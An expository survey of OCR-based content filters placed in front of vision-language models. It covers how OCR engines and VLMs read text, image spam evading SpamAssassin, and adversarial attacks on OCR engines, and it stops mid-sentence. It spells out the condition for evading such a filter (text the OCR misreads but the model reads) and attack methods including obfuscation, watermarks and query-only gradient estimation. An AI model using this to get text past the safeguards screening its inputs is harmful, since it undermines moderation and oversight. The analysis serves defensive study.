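# Text in images that OCR filters misread and vision-language models can read

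## How an OCR filter works and how two readers can disagree

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into a string of characters that a computer can store, search or check. Software that does this is called an OCR engine, and well-known free ones include Tesseract, EasyOCR and PaddleOCR. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text, and most current ones can read the writing in a picture.

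An OCR filter screens the text in an image before the image reaches a vision-language model (VLM). An OCR engine extracts the text, and a text classifier or keyword list checks the resulting string. If the string is acceptable, the system passes the original image to the VLM, the filter's target model. The filter is meant to catch words in an image that an ordinary text filter would catch in a chat box. OpenAI ran this kind of check on images sent to GPT-4V, its 2023 vision model.

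An OCR filter works only if the OCR engine and the target model recover the same text from an image, and sometimes they don't. The engine may return gibberish, or nothing, for a line that the model reads easily. The filter then approves a string that has little to do with what the model reads. How often this happens, and whether it will continue as OCR engines become vision-language models, depends a good deal on how each kind of program reads text.

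### The filter, step by step

*Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018) describes a large OCR pipeline built at Facebook. The software first resizes and normalises the image. A detection network then searches it for text and returns a rectangle around each word. A second network transcribes each cropped rectangle, and the system stores the words with their positions for other programs to use. *Improving Rotated Text Detection with Rotation Region Proposal Networks* (Huang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2018) reports that Rosetta extracted text from more than a billion public images and video frames a day and fed it to classifiers that helped find violations of Facebook's policies.

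When an OCR filter sits in front of a VLM, the classifier scores the extracted string, and a rule uses that score to block the image or pass it to the VLM. The VLM receives the image but not the string, so it must read the text again from the pixels, and no later step compares the two readings.

A misreading can enter at two places. If the detector finds no text, the engine returns an empty string, and an empty string contains nothing to forbid. If the detector finds the text but the recogniser gets the letters wrong, the classifier judges the wrong words. Rosetta had trouble where the two steps met. Its recogniser expected horizontal words, and Huang and colleagues found soon after launch that slanted text was the commonest source of mistakes, with a tilt of 20 degrees enough to cause failures. (A classifier may also wave through a string that the engine transcribed perfectly. That is a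 fault of the classifier, and no improvement in reading would cure it.)

Some moderation systems skip the second reading. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026), a company's report on its own child-safety product, describes a language model that receives the OCR text and a list of detected objects, but no pixels. In a test on 44 images where any danger lay mainly in the text, the system caught all 25 unsafe images but also flagged 8 of the 19 safe ones. ShieldGemma-2, a safety model that takes the image itself as input, caught 84% of the unsafe images. The test was small and the developers ran it themselves, but the results suggest that reading first and judging afterwards can work well on text that the OCR engine can read.

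The design still has this problem because the language model runs only if the visual stage has doubts about the picture or the OCR module detects text. If the OCR module misses a message in an innocent-looking photograph, the language model never receives it. The final reader is a child, who reads the picture itself rather than the text the OCR module extracts.

### How a traditional engine reads

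Tesseract, which Hewlett-Packard developed between 1984 and 1994 and released as open source in 2005, is the clearest example of the older method. *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (Smith, 2007) explains that the engine starts with an image in pure black and white and traces the outline of every connected shape. It groups the shapes into blobs and the blobs into lines, then divides the lines into words according to the gaps between them. Then it classifies the blobs as characters. If a word is poorly recognized, the engine takes the blob with the least certain classification and cuts it where its outline bends inward, in case two letters are touching. If that is not enough, it tries joining fragments, in case one letter has broken into pieces.

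Tesseract reads text mainly from the shapes of letters and the gaps between them, with modest help from a dictionary. Those gaps can be missing. Smith gave the example of a printed page with no horizontal gap between "of" and "financial". People hardly notice this because they recognise the words, but Tesseract has to rely mostly on geometry. For each way of cutting up a word, it collects candidates, such as the best dictionary word and the best raw string of characters. It then multiplies each candidate's distance from the stored letter shapes by a constant for that type of candidate, and keeps the one with the lowest result. Smith said the engine "contains relatively little linguistic analysis".

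Newer engines use a neural network instead of cutting words into letters, and Tesseract's *Command Line Usage* lists such a network alongside the older method. The usual technique is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Rosetta also used. The network divides the image of a word into narrow columns and assigns each column a probability for every character of the alphabet and for a "blank". The program then takes the most likely symbol in each column, merges adjacent repeats and deletes the blanks. In an example from Borisyuk and colleagues, the columns for the word LEARNING might yield L-EE-A-RR-N-I-NN-G, with hyphens for blanks. When a word contains a double letter, both letters are kept if a blank falls between them.

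PP-OCRv6, which Baidu released in June 2026, still works this way. In *PP-OCRv6*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) described a detector that finds the text and a recogniser that scales each line to 48 pixels high and reads it with CTC. A second branch, which acts as an implicit language model, helps train the network, but the program discards it at reading time. Some knowledge of likely spellings probably remains in the weights, but no component revises the output to make better sense. The preceding version also had a safeguard against awkward input. The *PaddleOCR 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) lists its four steps: image preprocessing, text detection, a check of each line's orientation, and recognition.

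Engines in this family vary widely in accuracy. *PP-OCRv5* (2026) reports average error scores on the document benchmark OmniDocBench of 0.329 for EasyOCR and 0.067 for the PP-OCRv5 engine, nearly a fivefold difference. A claim that "OCR" cannot read an image therefore means little unless it specifies which engine failed.

### How a vision-language model reads

A VLM has no separate step for finding text. It first fits the whole image within a size limit. OpenAI's documentation describes squares of 32 by 32 pixels, called patches, each of which uses some of the model's input. If an image needs more patches than the chosen setting allows, the system shrinks it. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives an example with 28-pixel patches. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075 by 1520 pixels and needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches. The standard limit is 1,568, so the system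 reduces the page to 924 by 1307 pixels. A letter 10 pixels high in the scan is then about 8.6 pixels high when the model encodes it.

The OCR engine may well work from the larger version. Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* states that its service uses the original image for OCR unless it exceeds 75 million pixels, and the A4 page has 1.6 million. So a filter built on Google's engine and a target model with Anthropic's standard limit would start from different pixels, however well each one reads. The mismatch depends on the model and its settings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for instance, keeps most images at full size by default.

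After resizing comes a chain that Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, set out in its standard form. A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, lists of numbers that summarise what each patch shows. A smaller network, the projector, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece. Each piece, or token, is a word or part of a word, and the model computes

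P(next token | tokens so far, image, prompt)

before it chooses one. A CTC recogniser computes only P(character | image) for each column and puts the results together afterwards. The difference between the two expressions lies in "tokens so far". Having written "Nutrition", a VLM gives a high probability to "Facts" even if the second word is a smudge, and Tang and Shin's example goes one step further, to the "Calories" that nearly always follow.

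This expectation of likely words is the model's language prior. It helps when the image is poor, but it can also make the model misread clear but improbable text or report text that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues tested for invented text on their own benchmark, where the largest PP-OCRv6 model scored 93.2% correct and four general VLMs scored 72.6% to 85.0%. They explained that a CTC output stays tied to visual features, while a VLM can continue with text that is merely plausible. They had an interest in the result, but their explanation fits how the two programs work.

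A VLM can also answer a question about a picture without writing down the picture's text. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) traced written words through several such models and found that the information becomes usable to the language part within particular bands of layers, whose position depends on how the designers connected vision to language. The model has no finished transcript at that point for a filter to check.

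OCR-specialised VLMs, such as DeepSeek-OCR and olmOCR, fall between traditional OCR engines and general VLMs. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the latest stage in a development from CTC recognisers to models that take in a full page and write out structured text. Like other VLMs, they have an encoder and a language model, but their developers train them mainly to transcribe. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) ranked the classes by language prior: strong in general VLMs, weaker in specialised ones, and "essentially none" in traditional OCR. Its tests on misspelled words broadly supported this ranking. "Essentially none" is a little too strong for Tesseract, which has a dictionary. Its language files for versions 4 and 5 still contain data on common words, according to San Diego State University's *Using Tesseract*.

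### Three readers and four outcomes

A person, an OCR engine and the target model can each try to read the text in an image. Researchers usually treat the person's reading as the true text and score the other two against it. Human legibility also matters in practice, because customers must be able to read an advertisement, while only the model needs to read a message meant for it. Whether the filter works depends only on whether the OCR engine and the target model each recover the text.

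| | Target model reads the text | Target model fails to read it |
|---|---|---|
| **OCR engine reads the text** | The classifier judges the same text that the model reads. | The filter may block an image whose text the model could not have used. |
| **OCR engine fails to read it** | Text that the filter never checked reaches the model. | The image passes, but the model does not recover its text. |

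Only the lower left cell, where the OCR engine misreads the text and the model reads it correctly, defeats the filter. An image that neither can read also passes, which looks like a filter failure in the log, but the model can't read the message. Making text harder to read is therefore not enough. The distortion has to disrupt the engine's reading while leaving the model's mostly intact.

The reading gap is the share of images whose text one reader recovers and another does not. The share that Tesseract misses and a given VLM reads can differ from the share that the VLM misses and Tesseract reads, and only the first is a danger to a filter built on Tesseract.

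### Scoring a transcription

The table treats reading as all or nothing, and real transcriptions are often partly right. The two usual measures count edits. Character error rate (CER) is the number of characters one must substitute, delete or insert to turn the transcription into the true text, divided by the number of characters in the true text. Word error rate (WER) does the same with whole words:

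WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the substitutions, deletions and insertions and N is the number of words in the true text. Since insertions count, a reader that adds enough extra text can score above 100%.

Suppose a shop sign reads "fresh bread sold here", which is 4 words and, with the spaces, 21 characters.

| Transcription | CER | WER | Contains "bread"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fresh broad sold here | 1/21 = 4.8% | 1/4 = 25% | No |
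| fresh bread here | 5/21 = 23.8% | 1/4 = 25% | Yes |
| fresh bre ad sold here | 1/21 = 4.8% | 2/4 = 50% | No |

A keyword list containing "bread" catches the second transcription and misses the others, although the second has by far the highest character error rate. One wrong letter in a listed word is enough to get it past an exact-match filter. A text classifier may still recognise a sentence with several letters wrong. Neither error rate therefore directly measures how often a filter fails, and a study of filters has to define what counts as a successful reading.

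The figures also depend on how the text is cleaned and scored. Lee and colleagues remove special characters and collapse spaces before scoring. Tang and Shin convert everything to lower case and strip punctuation. They also add a score that ignores word order, because the label on a bottle has no single correct reading order. For Chinese, which does not put spaces between words, Lee and colleagues count characters and report the character error rate (CER) instead of the word error rate (WER).

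### Why two separate failure rates are not enough

An image defeats the filter if the OCR engine misses its text and the model reads it. Separate totals for the engine and the model don't determine how many images do this. If the engine misses the text in 60 of 100 images and the model reads it in 70, the number that defeat the filter could be anywhere from 30 to 60.

The answer can be any whole number from 30 to 60. It cannot be higher because the engine missed only 60 images. The model read 70 images, and the engine read only 40, so at least 30 of the images the model read must be ones the engine missed.

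| Images out of 100 | Fewest | If the misses are unrelated | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| Engine reads, model fails | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| **Engine fails, model reads** | **30** | **42** | **60** |
| Both fail | 30 | 18 | 0 |

All three columns are consistent with the same pair of test results. The middle one comes from multiplying the two rates, 0.6 × 0.7, and there is seldom a good reason to trust it. Heavy blur makes an image hard for both readers, which puts more images in the bottom row and lowers the dangerous number towards 30. A distortion designed against the engine alone raises it. Finding the actual number requires a joint test, which gives both readers the same images and records the pair of results for each one.

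Published scores sometimes let us calculate a minimum share of samples that a VLM reads and an OCR engine misreads. On the English handwriting in Baidu's benchmark, Zhang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 67.8% for the largest PP-OCRv6 model and 73.2% for Qwen3-VL-235B, a general VLM from Alibaba. At least 5.4% of the handwriting samples must therefore be ones that the VLM read and the engine did not, and the true share could be as high as 32.2%. Over the whole benchmark, the engine scored higher, at 83.2% to 74.9%, but the share that only the VLM read could still be anywhere from zero to 16.8%.

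Even a test that runs the OCR filter and the vision-language model on the same images only shows how they handle those images. An attacker can choose what to send, and will send an image whose text the filter misreads and the model reads correctly.

### A string and no gradient

The difficulty of finding such a picture depends partly on what an attacker can learn about the engine. Many attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would raise or lower the model's score for an answer. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can calculate the gradient and follow it in small steps to an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different answer from the network.

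People call an OCR system non-differentiable because the service returns only a string, which doesn't change smoothly with the image. Brightening one pixel slightly almost always leaves the transcription unchanged. Changing enough pixels suddenly changes a letter, but an attacker can't see from the output that the letter was close to changing. Sun and colleagues add that a deployed system compresses the image, cuts it into tiles and writes files, and that these operations also break the chain of calculations needed for gradients. The term describes the service as seen from outside. The recogniser inside is usually an ordinary neural network that its developers trained with gradients, and anybody can compute those gradients for an engine with public weights, such as PP-OCRv6.

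Without the weights, an attacker has broadly three options. They can try variants and keep those that change the transcription. They can attack a substitute model whose weights they do have and hope that the result carries over, which Sun and colleagues consider unreliable against a specialised document model. Or they can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different versions of an image, turning the differences between the returned strings into numbers, and inferring which direction of change helps. A filter in service may also hide the string and reveal only whether the image went through, which gives the attacker even less information.

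Much of this concerns pixel noise too faint for people to notice. In the broad sense, a perturbation is any deliberate change to a text image, including a different font, odd spacing or a misspelling. Someone can try a few of these without knowing how the engine works internally.

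## Image spam and the SpamAssassin OCR plug-in, 2006 to 2007

Image spam is unwanted email that carries its message in a picture. The text of the email is empty or harmless filler, so a filter that checks only the text finds little to flag. Long before vision-language models existed, email filters faced a gap between what an OCR engine on a mail server could read and what the recipient could read.

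Image spam had existed for a few years before it became a nuisance. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *The rise and rise of image-based spam*, dated his first record of it to January 2003. The early pictures were clean and usually sat on a remote website. When email programs began to block remote images, spammers attached the pictures to the message. According to the mail-security company IronPort, image spam rose from 1% of all spam in June 2005 to 16% a year later. For late 2006, Cosoi (2006), in *The medium or the message?*, gave 30–40%, while iTnews' *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006* reported a McAfee figure of 65%. These estimates vary widely, presumably because each company counted the mail that reached its own systems, but all the companies saw a steep rise.

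### Reading the picture

An obvious way to filter image spam was to extract the text from the images and classify it like other email text. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, trained a classifier on the subject lines and bodies of emails, then also gave it the text that a commercial OCR engine found in the attachments. They set the threshold so that the classifier marked at most 1% of legitimate mail as spam. With their largest vocabulary, it missed 36.9% of the image spam in their own collection when it used only the subject and body, 25.3% when it also used the image text, and 19.0% when it used only the image text.

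They also typed out the text by hand to find out what perfect reading would achieve. The miss rates were 24.6% and 19.2%, almost the same as with OCR, so the engine's mistakes made little difference. The mistakes occasionally even helped, because some of the words the engine failed to read were financial terms that also appeared in the legitimate mail, which came from the energy company Enron.

The text in these pictures was not obscured, however. Fumera and colleagues, whose test emails dated from 2004 and 2005, wrote that spammers were not yet obscuring the text in images but expected them to start. By Graham-Cumming's account, spammers began drawing random lines and speckles over their text in about January 2006, eleven months before the paper by Fumera and colleagues came out.

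### Three points out of five

SpamAssassin, a free and widely used spam filter, scores each email with a set of rules. Each rule checks for one feature, such as a suspicious header or a known spam address, and adds its score, which can be negative, to the email's total if that feature is present. If the total exceeds 5, SpamAssassin labels the email as spam.

Maarten de Boer wrote an OCR plug-in that added one more rule to this scheme. It ran a free OCR engine called gocr on attached images and searched the output for eight words, including "stock", "money" and "million". If it found enough matches, it added 3 points to the email's score. His published code requires more than one match, though a later study describes one as enough. Three points weren't enough to mark an email as spam unless other rules added more. If gocr misread the words in an image, the plug-in added nothing.

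FuzzyOCR, an extension of de Boer's plug-in, replaced exact matching with approximate matching, so it tolerated some reading errors. A wiki page from Apache, which hosts SpamAssassin, describes the method. FuzzyOCR ignores capitalization and deletes spaces, digits and special characters. For each listed word, it then finds the closest part of the OCR output and calculates something like a character error rate between the two. By default, it counts a rate of up to 0.3 as a match.

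In Apache's example, gocr reads the V in "INVESTORS" as a backslash and a small L, producing "IN\lESTORS". Without the backslash, the first eight letters differ from "investor" in one place, and 1/8 = 0.125, so the word counts as a match. If the word list contained "stock", the same tolerance would let "shock" match it by mistake, at 1/5 = 0.2. A three-letter word such as "buy" must match exactly, since one error already comes to 0.33.

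FuzzyOCR's developer said in the comments under *Fighting image spam* (Edge, 2006) that screenshots were the only legitimate images likely to cause false alarms, and that administrators could remove most of these by adjusting the threshold for each word. The plug-in would probably still flag a screenshot that contained spam words.

### Text that people could still read

Spammers responded within weeks. By August 2006 Edge was describing pictures with a pale "snow" of random dots behind the text, which people could easily read past but which spoiled the OCR output. The FuzzyOCR developers began removing small specks before the scan. Other spammers left the letters unchanged and interfered with the steps before character recognition. They cut a picture into rectangles that the email's layout put back together, or spread the text over several frames of an animation so that no single frame was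 legible. The developers learned to merge the frames. Edge suspected that spammers were testing their messages on SpamAssassin before sending them, which was easy because it was free software.

Spammers could distort their text only so far, because somebody had to read the advertisement and want the product. Graham-Cumming noted that they had tried fonts that were very difficult for OCR engines to read and then apparently dropped them, presumably because recipients couldn't read them either. FuzzyOCR's developer made a similar point, that CAPTCHAs, the distorted words websites use to tell people from programs, can be as ugly as their designers like, while an advertisement has to appeal to somebody. Spammers borrowed the technique anyway. *The emerging role of visual pattern recognition in spam filtering*, by Roli, Fumera and Pillai, shows a spam image from January 2007 that looks very much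 like a CAPTCHA.

### Testing the plug-in and the whole filter

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how much the obscured text weakened SpamAssassin. They took 1,779 spam emails that had arrived in their own mailboxes between July 2006 and February 2007 and replaced every attached image with one they had generated. They left the senders, headers, links and body text unchanged.

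The starting image was as easy as possible for the plug-in, with clean text, several listed keywords and a font that gocr read well. The team then applied three kinds of obfuscation they had seen in real spam, each at ten strengths from 10% to 100%. Every email received its own random version at each setting, for a total of 53,370 obscured images. The team based the strength scale on the word error rates of gocr and Tesseract, and capped it at images that people could still read. They reported no reading test, so the cap seems to rest on their own judgement.

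The plug-in caught every clean image. Its results on the obscured ones were very uneven:

| Obfuscation | Plug-in's detection as the strength rose | Detection at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven colours in the letters and background | Fell rapidly from low strengths | 0% |
| Letters shifted up and down over coloured shapes | Fell slowly | About 66% |
| Strokes in the background colour cutting through letters | Held up until about 80% strength, then collapsed | 0% |

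The sudden collapse in the last row would fit an engine that recognises letters by their connected shapes. A few nicks leave a letter in one piece, but more nicks eventually break it into fragments that the engine can't recognise.

SpamAssassin as a whole did much better. Its best configuration, which added a statistical text classifier and online checks such as blacklists, still caught between 75% and 90% of the emails at full strength. The highest rate was probably for the shifted letters, where the plug-in still worked. With the other two kinds, the plug-in contributed nothing, and the rest of the filter caught the spam by other signs. The remaining 10–25% got through unless the plug-in could read the picture.

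Biggio and colleagues then put the original images back and added 253 emails that had more than one image. This time they ran SpamAssassin with and without the plug-in:

| Configuration | Without OCR | With OCR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules only | 31.6% | 41.3% | 9.7 |
| Basic rules and online checks | 46.2% | 51.4% | 5.2 |
| Basic rules and text classifier | 70.3% | 78.4% | 8.1 |
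| All of them | 80.8% | 86.8% | 6.0 |

The plug-in itself flagged about 25% of the real image spam. Since it raised the best configuration by only 6 points, roughly three in four of its catches were emails that SpamAssassin would have stopped anyway. (The middle rows may be the wrong way round. On the artificial images the study describes the online checks as clearly better than the text classifier, and the emails were nearly the same. The best configuration isn't affected.)

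The experiment covered only spam, so it could not measure how many legitimate emails the plug-in would have flagged. It used the simple plug-in instead of FuzzyOCR to isolate how the distortion affected text recognition. FuzzyOCR's approximate matching would have recognized some words with one or two wrong letters, but not a line that the OCR had turned into gibberish.

Some of the failure may also have been due to gocr itself. More than a decade later, Mertz told SpamAssassin's developers in *New Plugin TesseractOcr* that FuzzyOCR with gocr had missed drug names in bold, unobscured type. Tesseract did much better on the same images. His plug-in passed the extracted text to SpamAssassin's ordinary rules, so it didn't need a separate word list. However, one person who tried it found that the extra text slightly lowered the score of a spam email that the classifier had already recognised.

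### Treating the noise as evidence

If spammers damage their text on purpose, a filter can look for the damage. Roli and colleagues compared this to a guard who notices an intruder because of his camouflage. Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed simple image measurements to detect the damage in *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection* (2007), and described two of them in a companion paper, *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information* (2007). One detected broken or merged characters, and the other detected noise that interfered with the characters after the program converted the image to black and white.

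This approach makes it harder for spammers to evade the filter. OCR can still read lightly distorted text, and heavy distortion is itself a sign of spam that the filter can detect without reading the message.

Gargiulo and Sansone, in *Visual and OCR-Based Features for Detecting Image*, used garbled OCR output as a clue that an image was spam. Their program measured features such as the ratio of special characters to normal ones and the longest run of symbols, and combined these with measurements of the image's texture. It correctly classified 97% of a public collection of 5,306 images. It also correctly classified 96.98% of 3,395 emails from the University of Naples, but this result means much less because 3,244 of the emails were spam, so a program that called everything spam would have scored 95.6%. The OCR clues and the texture measurements each scored below 95.6% when used separately.

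The Naples set contained only 151 legitimate emails, so the test could hardly reveal the approach's main weakness, which is that innocent images are often noisy too. Gargiulo and Sansone left low-quality scans of documents for later work. Spammers could also make their images look more like legitimate ones. Cosoi, whose own filter ignored the text and compared an image's colours with those of known spam, warned that spammers had started to insert company logos as noise. A filter that learned from such images might block the company's real mail.

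### Rendering the whole email

Researchers still use OCR in spam filters, though for a somewhat different purpose. In *VBSF*, Hossary and Tomasin (2025) used it against emails whose source code differs from what appears on the screen, for instance because the sender hid harmless words in the formatting or split a suspicious word with invisible comments. Their system first renders the entire email as an image. Tesseract then extracts the visible text for two text classifiers, a neural network classifies the image as a whole, and a final classifier combines the three results.

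Reading the rendered page instead of the source raised one text classifier's accuracy from 94% to 96% and another's from 80% to 96%. The full system reached 98.3%. Its 1.2% false positives and 0.5% false negatives add up to the remaining 1.7%, so both figures are evidently shares of all emails. That would mean the system blocked about 2.3% of legitimate emails, which is a lot for a mail filter.

Rendering gives the filter the same picture that the recipient sees. It works well against tricks in the source code and the older trick of cutting an image into rectangles. But Tesseract still has to read the picture, and Hossary and Tomasin didn't test text distorted to defeat it. They altered only a few of their samples, with tricks such as inserting words and changing the type size. The neural network might catch some distorted images by their general appearance, which would be a newer form of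 the 2007 idea.

### From the inbox to the vision-language model

An OCR filter in front of a VLM has the same basic weakness as de Boer's plug-in, but it usually lacks the other evidence that made SpamAssassin robust. An email filter can also check the sender, route, links and body, and because spammers send in bulk, it can recognise images it has seen before. Cosoi reported that really new spam images appeared only about once a day. Someone who uploads an image to a VLM may send it only once, with an ordinary question. The service can check the account's history, but it depends far more on the OCR check than an email filter does. The most comparable 2007 result is therefore the 25% of real image spam that the plug-in flagged, and the whole filter's 86.8% is much less relevant.

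The limit on distortion is also different. A message meant only for a VLM doesn't have to appeal to a customer, so it can be distorted up to the point where the model can no longer read it. That point has to be measured.

Treating noise as evidence would also block more legitimate users of VLMs than of email. Fumera and colleagues could assume that people rarely sent legitimate emails with the whole message in a picture, but people routinely send VLMs crumpled receipts, screenshots and badly lit notes, often because they want help reading them. Rejecting every image with broken letters would turn away many of these users, and if the filter accepted all such images, it would again be relying on the OCR output.

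Rehearsal is as easy as it was in 2006, since anyone can try a picture on a free OCR engine before sending it.

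## Adversarial noise against OCR engines, from Tesseract to DeepSeek-OCR

Adversarial noise consists of small changes to an image's pixels that a program calculates to make one particular neural network return a different word. A person may notice nothing, or only a faint grain around the letters, whereas anyone could see the dots and strokes that spammers drew in 2006.

Adversarial noise exploits how a network weighs each pixel and leaves a letter's shape intact, whereas a stroke drawn through the letter removes part of the shape that every reader relies on. A very simple network might score a letter by multiplying each of 10,000 pixels by +1 or −1 and adding the results. An attacker who knows the signs can move every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction, which lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the score by only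 √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

Noise calculated for one network disrupts a second network with unrelated weights no more than random noise does. But real networks trained on similar images may share some weaknesses, so noise made for one sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer. Someone trying to get past an OCR filter would want noise that defeats the OCR engine and does not transfer to the target model.

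An attacker who wants to hide text from a filter also has a fairly easy goal, because an untargeted attack is often enough. It only has to make the OCR engine's output wrong, whereas a targeted attack has to make the engine return text the attacker has chosen.

### Turning words into their opposites

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked the neural network that was then new in Tesseract. Its weights were public, so they could rebuild the network and compute gradients. For each image, their program looked for the pixels that minimised

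c × (CTC loss for the chosen word) + (distance from the original image)²

The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a text, so the first term shrinks as the chosen word becomes more likely. The second term keeps the changes small, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

Song and Shmatikov chose pairs of antonyms that look alike, such as "hire" and "fire" or "ascend" and "descend", and rendered words from 120 such pairs in 16 font styles. Tesseract read nearly all the clean images correctly. On the altered images, it returned the antonym for 79% of the words in regular Courier and for 88% to 97% in the other styles. In a full-page example, Tesseract misread a statement welcoming an increase in American troops as welcoming a decrease.

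Song and Shmatikov also fed Tesseract's output to text classifiers, as an OCR filter does. They first searched for small spelling changes that would make a classifier misjudge a film review. From each of two collections, they then took 250 reviews for which such changes existed and calculated noise to make Tesseract produce the altered wording. The classifiers' accuracy on these reviews fell from 100% to 5% in the first collection and to 0% in the second. Because the reviews were chosen so that the altered wording would make the classifiers misjudge them, these figures show how reliably the noise produced that wording but are weak evidence of how often a classifier can be fooled. About 30% of the words had to change in the short reviews of the first collection, but only 1% to 2% in the second.

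Tesseract's network reads each word in the context of its line, so an altered word no longer fooled it when Song and Shmatikov moved the word to another document. Noise strong enough to survive printing and scanning was usually so strong that Tesseract rejected the image as too noisy and returned no text. They did get Tesseract to read a printed "superiority" as "inferiority", using changes about five times as large as in the digital version.

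Song and Shmatikov wanted the OCR engine to output a particular word, so a rejected image was a failure for them. A rejection might well help an attacker trying to get past an OCR filter, because the filter will pass the image on if it takes empty output to mean that the image has no text.

### Noise inside a watermark

Even faint noise looks like dirt on the white background of most pages. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (Chen and Xu, 2020) therefore confined the noise to the outline of a watermark, which people are used to ignoring. A follow-up, *FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020), applied the idea to the open-source engine Calamari-OCR and made it return the attacker's chosen text every time.

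The most useful result for filters came from a side test in which Chen and colleagues showed that a watermark can cause untargeted errors without any noise calculated from gradients. Calamari-OCR had read all the clean images correctly. With a plain grey watermark behind the words, its accuracy dropped to between 53% and 77% in four fonts and to 7% in Courier, whose thin strokes made it the most vulnerable.

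The same calculation can also improve recognition. When the team computed noise that favoured the correct text, Calamari-OCR's accuracy on the watermarked words returned to 100% in all five fonts. The changes were too small to have made the words much clearer to a person.

### Recognisers with a language model

Microsoft's TrOCR is closer in design to a VLM, with an encoder and a language model, though it reads only one line at a time. *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) tested its smallest version on 1,861 images of handwriting. Noise too faint to see pushed the character error rate above 100%. Targeted changes were much harder. The best method for replacing one token in each image with the model's tenth most likely choice succeeded in 25.7% of cases.

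At one noise level, the wrong output consisted of real words that were somewhat coherent, as one might expect from a decoder with a language prior. A filter that flags garbled strings could miss this kind of error.

Beerens and Higham had access to the model's weights, but Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, needed only the text that TrOCR returned. Their program added accent marks to letters before rendering the text, tried many combinations, and kept those that moved TrOCR's output further from the true text. The marks are visible, but in a survey of 200 people, between 80% and 99.5% still judged correctly whether each sentence was abusive. When Boucher and colleagues sent TrOCR's output to a toxicity classifier, a few marks lowered the classifier's accuracy from 87.6% to 31.8%.

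### An attacker who sees only the output

Sun and colleagues tried to do the same with faint pixel noise against DeepSeek-OCR, an OCR-specialised VLM. According to its developers' report, *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025), the model stores a page in compressed visual form and can recover more than ten text tokens from each visual token. Sun and colleagues believed theirs was the first attack on a generative OCR model to use only the returned string. The accent-mark search on TrOCR was an earlier and very similar attack, although it used visible marks and targeted a smaller model.

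A string has no gradient, but two strings can be compared, and the comparison gives a number. The study used

similarity = 2M / (A + B)

where A and B are the lengths of the two strings and M is the number of characters in the blocks they share. If an engine reads "fresh bread sold here" as "fresh broad sold here", both strings have 21 characters and share 20, so the similarity is 40/42, or about 0.95. Identical strings score 1.

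The attacker wants to push this number down. To find out which way to go, the program generates a random pattern that covers the whole image. It submits one copy of the image with the pattern added and another with the pattern subtracted. Suppose the first output has a similarity of 0.97 to the original reading and the second 0.93. Subtracting the pattern did more damage, so the program moves the image a little that way. With several patterns, it averages the results:

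estimated gradient = average of [(S(x + hu) − S(x − hu)) / 2h] × u

Here x is the image, u a random pattern, h its strength, and S the similarity score of the text that comes back.

A random pattern changes all the pixel values at once, so a step with q patterns takes 2q queries, plus one to check the new image, whatever the image's size. Testing each value separately would take two queries per value, or 6 million queries per step for a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which has 3 million values. Sun and colleagues allowed at most 181 queries per page.

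The number of queries per step doesn't grow with the image, but each step is less accurate on a larger image because the same number of random patterns captures less of the gradient. For q patterns and d pixel values, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is typically about √(q/d), where 1 is perfect agreement. With 10 patterns and a million values, it is about 0.003, even without other sources of error. Larger images therefore generally need more patterns or more steps to make the same progress.

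Comparing the returned strings introduces further errors. The test system rounded the pixel values and compressed the image as a JPEG before each reading, which could erase the difference between the two copies. If both copies then produce the same string, the pair gives the program no information.

### None of nine pages

Sun and colleagues had completed runs on nine English pages when they reported their results. They counted a run as successful if the output wasn't empty and its similarity to the original transcription was 0.05 or less. None of the nine pages reached this threshold. Controlled rewriting also failed, and attempts to change short passages on Chinese pages didn't change the output.

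The model failed badly on some of its demonstration pages, which the team left out of the count. On one page, the output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model repeated itself and printed parts of its own instructions. Even so, the similarity was only 0.057, which would have narrowly missed the threshold. On another page, the output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151, but the phrase the attack was meant to insert never appeared.

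The threshold is much stricter than an attack on a filter requires. To score 0.05 by dropping text and copying the rest perfectly, DeepSeek-OCR would have had to drop more than 97% of the page's text. A filter can fail because one sentence is missing, which would hardly change the similarity score of a long page. The nine failures show that this attack did not destroy whole pages within its query budget, but not how often it removed or altered a line that a filter needed.

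It is also unclear how much of the damage came from the way the noise was calculated. Sun and colleagues planned to compare their noise with random noise, blur and JPEG compression, and to read clean pages repeatedly to see how much the output varied on its own, but they had not finished these runs.

### Transfer to other readers

Song and Shmatikov reported that their noise did not transfer from the new Tesseract to its older version, or to the engines GOCR and OCRopus, though they gave no figures. OCRopus also uses a neural network, but it was protected because it first converts each pixel to pure black or white, which removes nearly all the noise.

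Chen and Xu did publish figures. They calculated noise for a Chinese OCR engine, with the aim of changing one character in each of 158 sentences, and then gave the same images to Tesseract:

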